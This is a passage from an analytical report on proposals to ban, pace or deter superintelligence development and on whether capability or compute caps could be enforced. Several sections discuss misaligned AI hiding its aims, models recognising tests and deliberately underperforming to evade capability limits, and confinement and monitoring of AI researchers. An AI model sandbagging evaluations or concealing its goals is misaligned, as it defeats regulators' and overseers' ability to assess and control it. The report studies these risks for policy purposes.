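| Superintelligence | After decades, if necessary | Around 2040, or later if alignment remains unsolved |

Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why the plan doesn't simply halt AI development. Arms-control treaties tend to break down. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. The authors estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of AI chips, and that a secret project using the rest might need a little over a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Chips and algorithms would also keep improving, until a university's hardware was enough to train a dangerous model. Alexander adds that a long delay would leave people exposed to dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

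Kokotajlo and his co-authors are sympathetic to a full shutdown, which they call "Plan S", and would prefer it if they expected the deal to last and thought more capable AI would add little to safety research. But they think even a well-run shutdown could plausibly collapse within about a decade. The evidence for this is thin, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970, although North Korea left it. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that the team remains very uncertain about them.

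A collapse of the deal might be worse under Plan A than under a shutdown, because companies would have kept building data centres and the new race could begin with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power. To deal with this, Plan A proposes "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". China would put its new data centres in Canada, and the United States would put its in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its chips before its rival could seize them. Scher and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement to keep states from leaving a halt.

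The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the two governments would have no procedure for settling disputes short of this destruction. In one episode of the story, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning while it works. American regulators want to ban the method but Chinese regulators do not, so the two presidents argue and threaten each other until they agree. Kokotajlo replied that the team would gladly adopt a better procedure if anyone proposed one, and that even muddling through would be better than today's race.

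Plan A estimates a 5–20% chance that governments will adopt something like it. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo put the risk of total catastrophe under the plan at roughly 15%. Scher and colleagues hold that a 10% risk of extinction is enough to justify a halt, so the plan would exceed their threshold. Kokotajlo answers that every alternative is worse, including a halt that collapses into another race.

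### Permission to continue, with conditions

A conditional treaty would require less of governments than a prohibition. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten propose a compute threshold above which developers would have to accept outside audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause a project if it found the risk unacceptable. Very large training runs could otherwise go ahead, whereas MIRI's treaty would make them illegal regardless of what an audit found.

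Governments could sign such a treaty without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, and several already have safety institutes that could begin the audits. But without an agreed standard of safety, the auditors, like ControlAI's regulator, would have to either reject nearly every large model or rely on tests that might miss a serious fault.

The leading developers have also asked for something between an unrestricted race and a ban. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), by mid-July 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had each published detailed and similar proposals for regulating frontier AI. That month 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support international work on tools that would make a slowdown possible, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate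 slowdown.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Anthropic has since begun working on how to measure capability for this purpose.

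In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues against a ban because he thinks the chance of disaster depends on what developers do and is not fixed. He says careful training, better ways to look inside models and a willingness to hold a model back would reduce the risk. Prohibitionists would agree that these things help, but doubt that anyone knows how to make them sufficient for superintelligence.

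On 23 September Amodei and Altman made their case to the UN Security Council. Borenstein and Peltz (2026) reported in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* that Amodei asked countries to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to put AI safety at the centre of the following year's G20 discussions.

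Critics doubted the companies' motives. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they would not, the proposal was a bid for rules that would favour them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning that competition and was about to sell shares to the public. Karpf concluded that someone other than the industry should set the pace.

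A more basic limitation is time. Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, since otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. MIRI put that lead at about six months in 2025, and the critic of Plan A put it at perhaps eight months in 2026. Kokotajlo thinks solving alignment will probably take more than a year, even with AI's help. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, from August 2026, suggests extending the American lead. Without a longer lead, pacing could provide enough time only if China joined in, and then it would need much of the same verification as a ban.

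### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, doubt that states would keep to a moratorium. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would forbid, and that a treaty without verification would not stop them.

Deterrence would rely on fear instead of a prohibition. If one state came close to building superintelligence, its rivals would expect it to dominate them, or to lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Either would give them a reason to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

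Sabotage might begin with spies or hackers secretly corrupting a training run. If that failed, a state could attack the project's power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. Data centres are big, fragile and hard to hide, so states could carry out the threat with weapons they already have. To keep the standoff stable, the three authors want governments to explain in advance what would provoke an attack, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see enough of their projects to avoid panic. Ordinary AI development could continue, and states would not need to trust each other's promises.

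Deterrence requires a government to know when to strike, which is difficult, as the critic of Plan A argues about the plan's threat to destroy chips. In the Cold War, radar could show each side whether the other had launched its missiles. No such signal exists for an intelligence explosion, so a government would have to rely on experts who often disagree. It might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. It could also use AI as an excuse to damage a rival whose economy depended more heavily on chips than its own did.

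This is why Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on sabotage. Deterrence might still help enforce a treaty, and MIRI's draft allows force as a last resort. Deterrence alone would give researchers more time but no agreement on how to use it.

### What a ban would cost

Amodei makes the most personal argument against a long delay. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5–10 years. If he is right, a halt of several decades would lead to a very large number of deaths that AI could have prevented, unless more limited AI produced the same cures. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up beneficial AI and the American lead, and would hurt industry and financial markets.

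A halt would keep some of AI's benefits. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving now, its effects over the next 20 years would be comparable to the internet's. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models and exempts some medical tools. The loss would be the additional benefits of stronger systems, which nobody can estimate reliably.

Other opponents doubt that the danger is great enough to justify any such loss. The journalist Timothy B. Lee, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, rejects the assumption that a superintelligence would be nearly omnipotent. Rapid progress in AI does not refute his view, since a system might outperform every scientist and still be unable to overpower a government. Amodei does fear losing control of AI, but in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) he wrote that some early campaigners had demanded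 "extreme actions without having the evidence that would justify them". By September he was calling for a slowdown because of recent progress, though still not for a ban.

The US government's main concern is competition, and its *2025 AI Action Plan* is titled "Winning the Race". Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control were "not a reason to pause" AI or to create new global bodies, and invited allies to share in American technology. Sacks argues that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. This is a strong objection to the United States stopping alone. It is a weaker objection to a verified agreement that also binds China, although the United States would still give up its lead.

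Open research would suffer as well. The Action Plan encourages companies to release open-weight models, partly because academics and small firms need models they can study and modify without a large company's permission. MIRI's treaty would outlaw some research altogether, and Plan A advises against publishing the weights of frontier models. Kokotajlo has said that Plan A would still work reasonably well without that restriction. MIRI could not easily make a similar concession, because a published discovery that made training more efficient would weaken its caps everywhere.

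### Who would hold the power

Dean Ball's warning about a monopoly on advanced AI applies to any plan that puts a few governments in charge of it, including MIRI's.

Plan A has a different problem. People would go on using AI for nearly everything, in data centres that governments could monitor. According to the critical essay on the plan, guaranteed privacy would cover at most 100,000 H100s' worth of computing worldwide, while as many as 100 billion H100s' worth could run without it. A government that ignored the privacy rules could read a company's plans or a politician's strategy. Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse in a race, where fewer companies would be at the frontier and the public would know less about how they train their models. He added that only a shutdown could seriously be called less threatening than Plan A.

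A commenter on the essay took this further, arguing that any plan to develop powerful AI and share it fairly has a similar version in which the people in charge keep the power for themselves, and that they would have every reason to switch to it. By this argument, only a halt avoids the problem, because nobody would have the AI.

MIRI's reply is similar. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement creates some opportunities for authoritarian rule, but argue that it creates fewer than the present course, which they expect to leave superintelligence under the control of ten people at most. This comparison is convincing for the period of the halt, because the power to forbid large training runs is much smaller than the power a controllable superintelligence would give its owner. It is less convincing for the end of the halt, when MIRI would allow a single global project to develop AI,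 because whoever ran that project could have the monopoly Ball fears.

### Using stronger models to solve alignment

Ball also argues that researchers cannot learn to control superintelligence without building at least parts of it. Kokotajlo argues more specifically that human researchers alone would probably need more than a decade to solve alignment, while a billion AI researchers, as capable as humans and thinking a hundred times faster, might do it in a few years.

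These AIs might not be trustworthy, so Plan A relies at first on confining them. Their data centres' outside connections would be so slow that copying a model's weights over them would take decades. Guards would search visitors for storage devices. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything the researchers did and report anything suspicious to people. Scientists would also deliberately build some misaligned models to test whether they could escape. Plan A does not expect these measures to hold a superintelligence, so it would stop at the level of human experts. The confined AIs would first help make themselves reliable enough for harder research.

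Confinement does not ensure that the research is correct. Nate Soares of MIRI expects people working with AIs on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the correct answer is that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who had come that far would be unlikely to accept it. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their book that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust with the task.

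Kokotajlo accepts part of this. A capable, misaligned AI might hide its aims until it no longer needed to, so researchers could not find every fault by testing. Whether automated research would work therefore depends on how well people can check it. They can confirm a mathematical proof without trusting its author, but they have no comparable way to check a claim that a new training method will keep a superintelligence honest.

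Researchers could still study existing models during a halt, but if Ball is right, what they learn may not apply to much stronger ones.

Soares sees some hope in attempting Plan A, because it might produce evidence alarming enough to persuade world leaders to shut everything down. Soares thinks a shutdown would have a real chance of working, but leaders would have to recognise the evidence in time and be willing to switch off the AIs that were by then doing most of the world's work.

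## Whether general capability can be measured well enough to enforce a ban

A ban on superintelligence, Plan A's rising ceiling, and the slower pace that Amodei wants would all be easier to enforce if regulators could measure how capable a model is. ControlAI leaves the science of measurement to the last phase of its plan, and most of the other plans use training compute as a substitute.

No current measure of general capability meets all the requirements for enforcing a legal limit on it. A court would have to be able to apply the definition to a particular model, and two laboratories testing the same model would have to reach the same answer. A higher score would have to mean greater danger, or the law would ban harmless products and allow dangerous ones. The test would have to stay accurate even if the developer or the model itself deliberately lowered the score. Developers would also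 have to predict the score before training, because someone could steal or leak a finished model.

### Tests that run out

Researchers usually measure AI with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with known answers. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, but models soon get nearly everything right. A recent example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. The best score was about 5% when it launched in July 2025. QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated.

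A saturated benchmark can show that a model is strong but not how strong, so it can't give a regulator evidence that the model is below a legal limit. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies have the same problem with their own safety policies, since they justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk stays under some level. The post suggests testing models on problems that nobody has solved. Such problems would take longer to saturate, but nobody knows in advance how hard they are, so a model's failure to solve one proves little about the limits of its capability.

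### How long a task an AI can do

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, records how long skilled people take to do various tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, it was nearly five hours. Anthropic notes that this figure describes how hard the tasks are for a person, not how long the model runs. In Anthropic's coding tool, 99.9% of the model's turns ended within about 42 minutes.

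METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under two hours to more than twenty, so a regulator enforcing a ten-hour limit could not have told whether the model exceeded it. The critical post *Anthropic is going all in on ability without intelligence* adds that METR's longer tasks also tend to need more specialised knowledge, so the score mixes persistence with expertise. METR is also running out of long enough tasks. According to TokenFeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first*, METR reported that it could not reliably measure an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Longer tasks would help, but they require paying experts to spend days or weeks on each one.

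### One scale for many benchmarks

Another approach is to combine benchmarks, so that new ones can take over as old ones saturate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using 1,324 test results. They assumed that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the model's capability C, the benchmark's difficulty D and a slope α, which reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty:

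score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the model should score 50%. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so on a benchmark with a slope of 1 where GPT-4 scores 50%, the formula predicts 74% for GPT-5. A computer finds the values that best fit all the results at once, which makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test.

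Epoch publishes a rescaled version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra. The index also agrees fairly well with METR's time horizons. Ho and colleagues' capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizons, and by their formula a model's time horizon doubles with each gain of about four and a half index points.

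Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* includes a table that gives a range for most scores. Opus 4.5 scored 150 (147 to 153) and GPT-5.2 scored 152 (149 to 157). The range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was 13 points wide. Since November 2026 Epoch has also estimated the probability that one model is more capable than another. It gave GPT-6 Astra a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, but only a 72% chance against Claude Opus 5.5. A court could rely on the first comparison but probably not on the second.

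Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model. On a coding benchmark, Claude models did better than the researchers' formula predicted, and on one that used images, they did worse. A regulator worried about hacking would care more about the coding result than about the overall score.

A model's score can also change when the model does not. Epoch's new statistical method moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by about one point on average. Under Ho and colleagues' formula, a benchmark score of 100% would imply infinite capability, so statisticians have to replace it with a slightly lower number. Tim H (2026) shows in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the choice of number also affects the results. The law could specify one version of the index, but its benchmarks would eventually saturate.

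A critical essay, *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same size as the step from 115 to 130. A cap could still work despite this objection, because a regulator mainly needs to rank models correctly. The objection is more serious when deciding how far below a danger point to set the cap.

### AGI as an examination

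A court might find it easier to apply a definition based on people. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, including reasoning, memory, vision and speed, and adapted tests that psychologists give to people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories.

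Two examiners might disagree about whether a model meets the definition, because it specifies types of task rather than a fixed set of questions. Anyone can assess a model by hand and add the best tests available at the time. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition also leaves open whether a model qualifies if it performs well only when someone prompts it. A developer and a prosecutor would probably answer that question differently.

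The total can also mislead because, as *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues, an average lets great strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A model with a zero in long-term memory and perfect scores in everything else would get 90%. It would not be AGI by this definition but could still be dangerous.

This examination cannot identify superintelligence, because its scale stops at the level of an educated adult. Examiners applying the usual definition literally would have to compare a model with the best people in the world at essentially every mental task. They could use a sample of tasks, but they would need a rule for how many a model may lose to people and still count as superintelligent.

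### Limiting how well a model predicts text

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki argues that the intelligence of AI models comes mainly from learning to predict text, so companies should track how well a model predicts after pretraining. This measure, called pretraining loss or log-perplexity, does not depend on exam questions, and a lower value means better prediction. OpenAI calculates it on internal code that it keeps out of the training data.

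The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). If these losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability a model typically gave to the correct next fragment of text rose from 37% to 47%. Pachocki wants companies to agree on a limit and stay within it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour.

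Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that loss has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers can also predict it before training. Loss may be harder for a model to fake, because it is measured before the reinforcement learning that could reward the model for hiding its capabilities. But a developer could still report a false figure.

Loss also shows changes in the pace of progress. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

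However, predicting a model's loss is not the same as predicting its abilities. Pachocki expects important new abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but admits, "I don't know what those capabilities will be" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models divide words into more fragments than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per fragment. A simple comparison would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to a shared limit than they are.

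### What Anthropic would measure

Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's loss curve and three objections to using loss as the limit. Reinforcement learning makes models more capable without changing their pretraining loss. Developers can change the measured loss by changing how they train or test a model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

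oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives some of Kaplan's evidence. The scores come from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A law that prohibited models with a loss below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. Mowshowitz (2026) similarly points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's published figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Mowshowitz still considers loss a good candidate for one measure among several.

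Kaplan also wants several measures, covering a model's general capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic would share data with OpenAI and other companies. Kaplan discusses independent testers and evaluators who would work inside the companies, and suggests that scrutiny by regulators might discourage companies from manipulating the figures.

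Anthropic had already published some figures of this kind in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power.

The speed of research is probably the most relevant of Kaplan's measures to a ban, since AI that improves AI is the most likely route to superintelligence. It is also hard to measure. METR had extensive access to internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence still had several plausible interpretations, and both METR and Anthropic's researchers were very uncertain how to combine it. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

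Using several measures makes cheating harder, because a company would have to manipulate all of them. But a law would need a rule for when the measures give conflicting results, because a court has to decide whether someone broke the law. Companies that are pacing themselves can discuss such cases.

### A cap at 180 points

Suppose a government bans any model with a true score above 180 on Epoch's index, six points above the record. The regulator sees only a measured score. Assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, which roughly fits the ranges Epoch gave for several leading models, which were 6 to 8 points wide. To be safe, the regulator rejects any model that measures above a lower cutoff, such as 178 (a two-point margin) or 174 (a six-point margin).

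| True score | Correct decision | Chance of error, two-point margin | Chance of error, six-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 172 | Allow | 0.1% | 16% |
| 176 | Allow | 16% | 84% |
| 181 | Reject | 7% | 0.02% |

With the smaller margin, the regulator would miss about one in fourteen models that were just over the cap. The larger margin would almost eliminate misses, but the regulator would reject most models that scored 176 and about half of those as capable as Fable 5.2, which is already on the market.

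Retesting would create a loophole. If errors were independent, a developer who submitted the 181-point model five times would have a 29% chance of passing at least once with the smaller margin. The regulator would have to limit retests or average the results. Averaging would not remove errors that affect every test in the same way, such as a benchmark's tendency to underrate a particular kind of model.

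Deliberate underperformance is such an error. A developer could give the model poor tools or badly written prompts. Tools and prompts affect performance enough that Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) made separate forecasts for AI agents with and without much effort to bring out their best performance. A model might also recognise a test and hold back, and Pachocki expects models to get better at recognising tests. If a model with a true score of 184 underperformed by six points, it would pass half the time with the two-point margin and about 2% of the time with the six-point margin. If it underperformed by more, even the six-point margin would not be enough.

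The regulator would also want to stop a forbidden model before training, which means forecasting its capability, and forecasts have larger errors than tests. In December 2025 Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models were improving by 0.55 units a year on their scale, or about 13 points on Epoch's. At that rate, the top score would have risen about 16 points from GPT-5's in August 2025 to November 2026. It rose 24, and the eight-point error is larger than either margin. A developer knows more about its own next model than outsiders know about the whole industry, so it could probably forecast better, but it would also have a reason to make the forecast low.

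All these calculations take the figure of 180 for granted. Nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 180, or at any other score.

### Can the law come before the test?

Critics of AI legislation argue that governments should not make rules about things nobody can yet measure. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, Khan (2026) makes this argument about a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework would have companies test for "severe risk" but does not define the term. It also covers loss of control and AI that improves itself, neither of which has an accepted test. Government evaluators would develop the methods later, together with the companies they would evaluate.

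Khan argues that a duty to monitor something the field cannot define binds nobody until it can be measured. Her example is a 2022 US law that requires companies to report serious cyber incidents. Four years after Congress passed it, there was still no settled definition of which incidents they must report. The same objection applies to a prohibition on AI that "surpasses human intelligence", though Khan was not writing about a ban.

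One reply is that the law often relies on categories that need expert judgement. Drug regulators decide whether a medicine is safe and effective, and courts decide whether a surgeon took reasonable care, even when experts disagree. A definition only has to be good enough for its purpose. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, take this approach to limiting the compute that companies use to improve AI. They want a definition that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way, and would rather restrict some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress.

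This is a good reply for licensing, where a regulator can refuse a licence when experts disagree. It is less convincing for criminal law, because American courts can strike down a criminal statute that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. Drug regulators also have clinical trials, and judges have many earlier cases. A panel on superintelligence would have neither, so it could more easily defend a cap set far below the suspected danger level than one close to it.

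### Results that would make a cap workable

Independent laboratories would have to test the same models without consulting one another and get scores within a point or two of each other. They would need secret questions, and a supply of harder ones to replace those that models had solved. Their scores would have to keep matching for several generations of models, including models that work in new ways.

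To test resistance to cheating, researchers could train models to hide known abilities, then ask evaluators who haven't been told what those abilities are to find them. Regulators could base the margin on how much the evaluators missed. To test forecasts, developers could register a predicted score with the regulator before each large training run. If the prediction errors stayed smaller than the margin for several years, the regulator could begin to refuse runs based on a forecast.

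Connecting the score with danger would be harder. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes one method, in which novices carry out a simulated version of the main steps of a biological attack, some with an AI model's help and some without. If models below a certain score consistently gave little help and models above it gave a lot, regulators would have a reason to set the cap at that score.

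Nobody can run a similar trial of a superintelligence taking over the world. For that danger, capping the ability to do AI research would make more sense than capping general capability, because researchers can compare AI with people on real research projects before superintelligence exists. They would still have to show how much of that ability is safe to allow.

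## Whether limits on training and research can hold as algorithms improve

Nobody can yet measure capability well enough to enforce a limit on it, so most of the plans limit training compute instead. A compute limit weakens every year as researchers find ways to train an equally capable model with fewer operations.

### How a fixed cap loosens

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years a developer training at a cap of C FLOP gets a model that would have taken C × g^t FLOP at the start. MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models as capable as today's 10^26 FLOP models once g^t reaches 100. That takes log 100 ÷ log g years, or 4.2 years if g is 3 and 2.6 years if g is 6.

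| Years after the cap begins | Worth of 10^24 FLOP if g = 3 | Worth of 10^24 FLOP if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 1.3 × 10^27 |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10^26 | 7.8 × 10^27 |

At the faster rate, developers who obey MIRI's cap could, in just under four years, train a model that matches one trained today at Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP.

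The formula assumes that algorithms improve at a constant rate. A halt might slow this improvement, and AI that does research might speed it up.

### Where the estimates come from

To estimate g, researchers collect models from different years, record how much compute each one took and how well it performed, and fit a curve that separates gains due to extra compute from gains that came with time. Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which measured how well language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The study found that the compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months. The plausible range was 5 to 14 months, so g could have been from 1.8 to 5.3.

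In December 2025, Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used general capability scores instead and put g at about 6. One likely reason for the higher figure is that text prediction doesn't measure what models learn from reinforcement learning. For example, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. By contrast, OpenAI's loss has fallen much faster since early 2026, but measured capability gains have not sped up nearly as much.

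MIRI's much higher estimate, sixtyfold a year, is for matching a model that already exists. This is easier than building a better one, partly because developers can train on the stronger model's answers. MIRI's treaty would leave today's models in use, so the higher rate may apply until developers under the cap match those models.

Scher cites research showing that several of the most important innovations give different benefits in small and large training runs. If they mostly help large runs, a developer limited to 10^24 FLOP would gain less than the averages suggest, and the cap would stay effective for longer.

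### What a cap of 10^27 FLOP would have stopped

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributes this to rapid algorithmic progress and says that outsiders have usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic's models take.

Aguirre's cap would have stopped none of these models if regulators had counted each training run separately, because each model used less than a tenth of the cap. Aguirre proposed it in March 2025. If g was 3 over the next 21 months, 10^26 FLOP in December 2026 was equivalent to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in March 2025. If g was 6, it was equivalent to 2.3 × 10^27, more than twice the cap. Developers may therefore already have passed the capability level that the cap represented when Aguirre proposed it.

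The largest models are harder to judge. The LessWrong user Vladimir_Nesov supposed that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train. He guessed that Anthropic's next, larger model, whose training the company had postponed to January 2027, would take about 1.5 × 10^27. If both figures are right, the cap would have allowed Fable but would stop its successor.

Aguirre's accounting rule would make the cap stricter, because it also counts the earlier models that a new one learned from. Four successive models of Fable's supposed size would together exceed the cap. Read literally, the rule might also count an AI that graded the model's answers during training or wrote the training code, since either could have changed the result. Anthropic has not published enough about how its models descend from one another for outsiders to calculate the total.

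backslashN called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute. Plan A, for example, would make training methods public on the assumption that governments could watch every cluster large enough to use them. Vladimir_Nesov replied that the danger depends on how much compute the most worrying abilities need. By his estimate, matching Fable 5.0 would still take about 10^26 FLOP even with the better methods of 2026. That is a hundred times MIRI's cap, so a cap that low would still hold developers back if governments adopted it now, though perhaps not for long.

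### Lowering the cap, or replacing it

Governments could lower the cap each year as algorithms improve, which all three plans allow. But to hold capability constant for five years, a cap of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10^21 if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, or 1.3 × 10^20 if they become six times as efficient. A single H100 could perform the smaller amount in a day and a half. Governments would eventually have to monitor ordinary people's computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it is possible.

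Regulators would also have to guess g, the factor by which algorithmic efficiency grows each year, in advance, while developers keep their best methods secret. If regulators assumed 3 and the true figure was 6, the cap would be eight times too loose after three years. If they guessed too high, they would ban harmless models.

Governments could instead set limits on capability. *Keep the Future Human* accepts that compute may one day become "largely irrelevant", and that governments would then need rules based on risk or capability. Better algorithms would not weaken capability limits, but regulators would have to notice when a developer exceeded them.

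Anthropic's experience suggests that outsiders might be late to notice when AI speeds up AI progress. The company's safety policy has an early-warning threshold and a main threshold, which is met when progress is at least twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold, though METR agreed with the company that they posed little catastrophic risk. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it might "imminently meet" the main threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Outsiders learned about a possible crossing months after it happened, even though the company was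 trying to track it.

### MIRI's case for restricting research

The remaining option is to slow the improvement of algorithms. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but think a long halt requires it, for three reasons.

One is steady progress. At a threefold improvement each year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch also shrinks threefold.

Algorithmic progress sometimes comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, according to Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. That equals nearly two years of ordinary progress. Governments would have some warning that a cap was failing if progress were steady, but they might have none if it jumped.

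Their last reason is that researchers might find an entirely different way to build AI that needs far less compute. The draft treaty mentions imitating the brain and evolving programs with genetic algorithms. Scher and colleagues also point out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, which suggests much more efficient algorithms exist.

Limiting the chips available for experiments would not be enough by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits would dramatically slow algorithmic progress, and recommends combining them with other measures, such as laws. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments would probably need some research restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months.

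*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* presents a more optimistic view of controlling hardware. It suggests that if the whole world stopped making AI chips, restrictions on research might not be needed to delay dangerous AI by decades. This conclusion seems to depend on research slowing down once chips become scarce. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the existing chips would be a hundred times as effective after about four years.

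If a research ban cut effort on frontier research to 10% of its earlier level, the top of Scher's range, and progress slowed in proportion, the 4.2 years in the first calculation would become 42. Progress might slow less than that, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas or have AI do the work.

### What MIRI would forbid, and how it would check

Under MIRI's draft, an international division for research controls would decide which restricted research could continue under supervision and which would be banned. Governments would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research, or supplying chips for it. This would prevent a company from dividing a project among several countries so that no single part broke the law.

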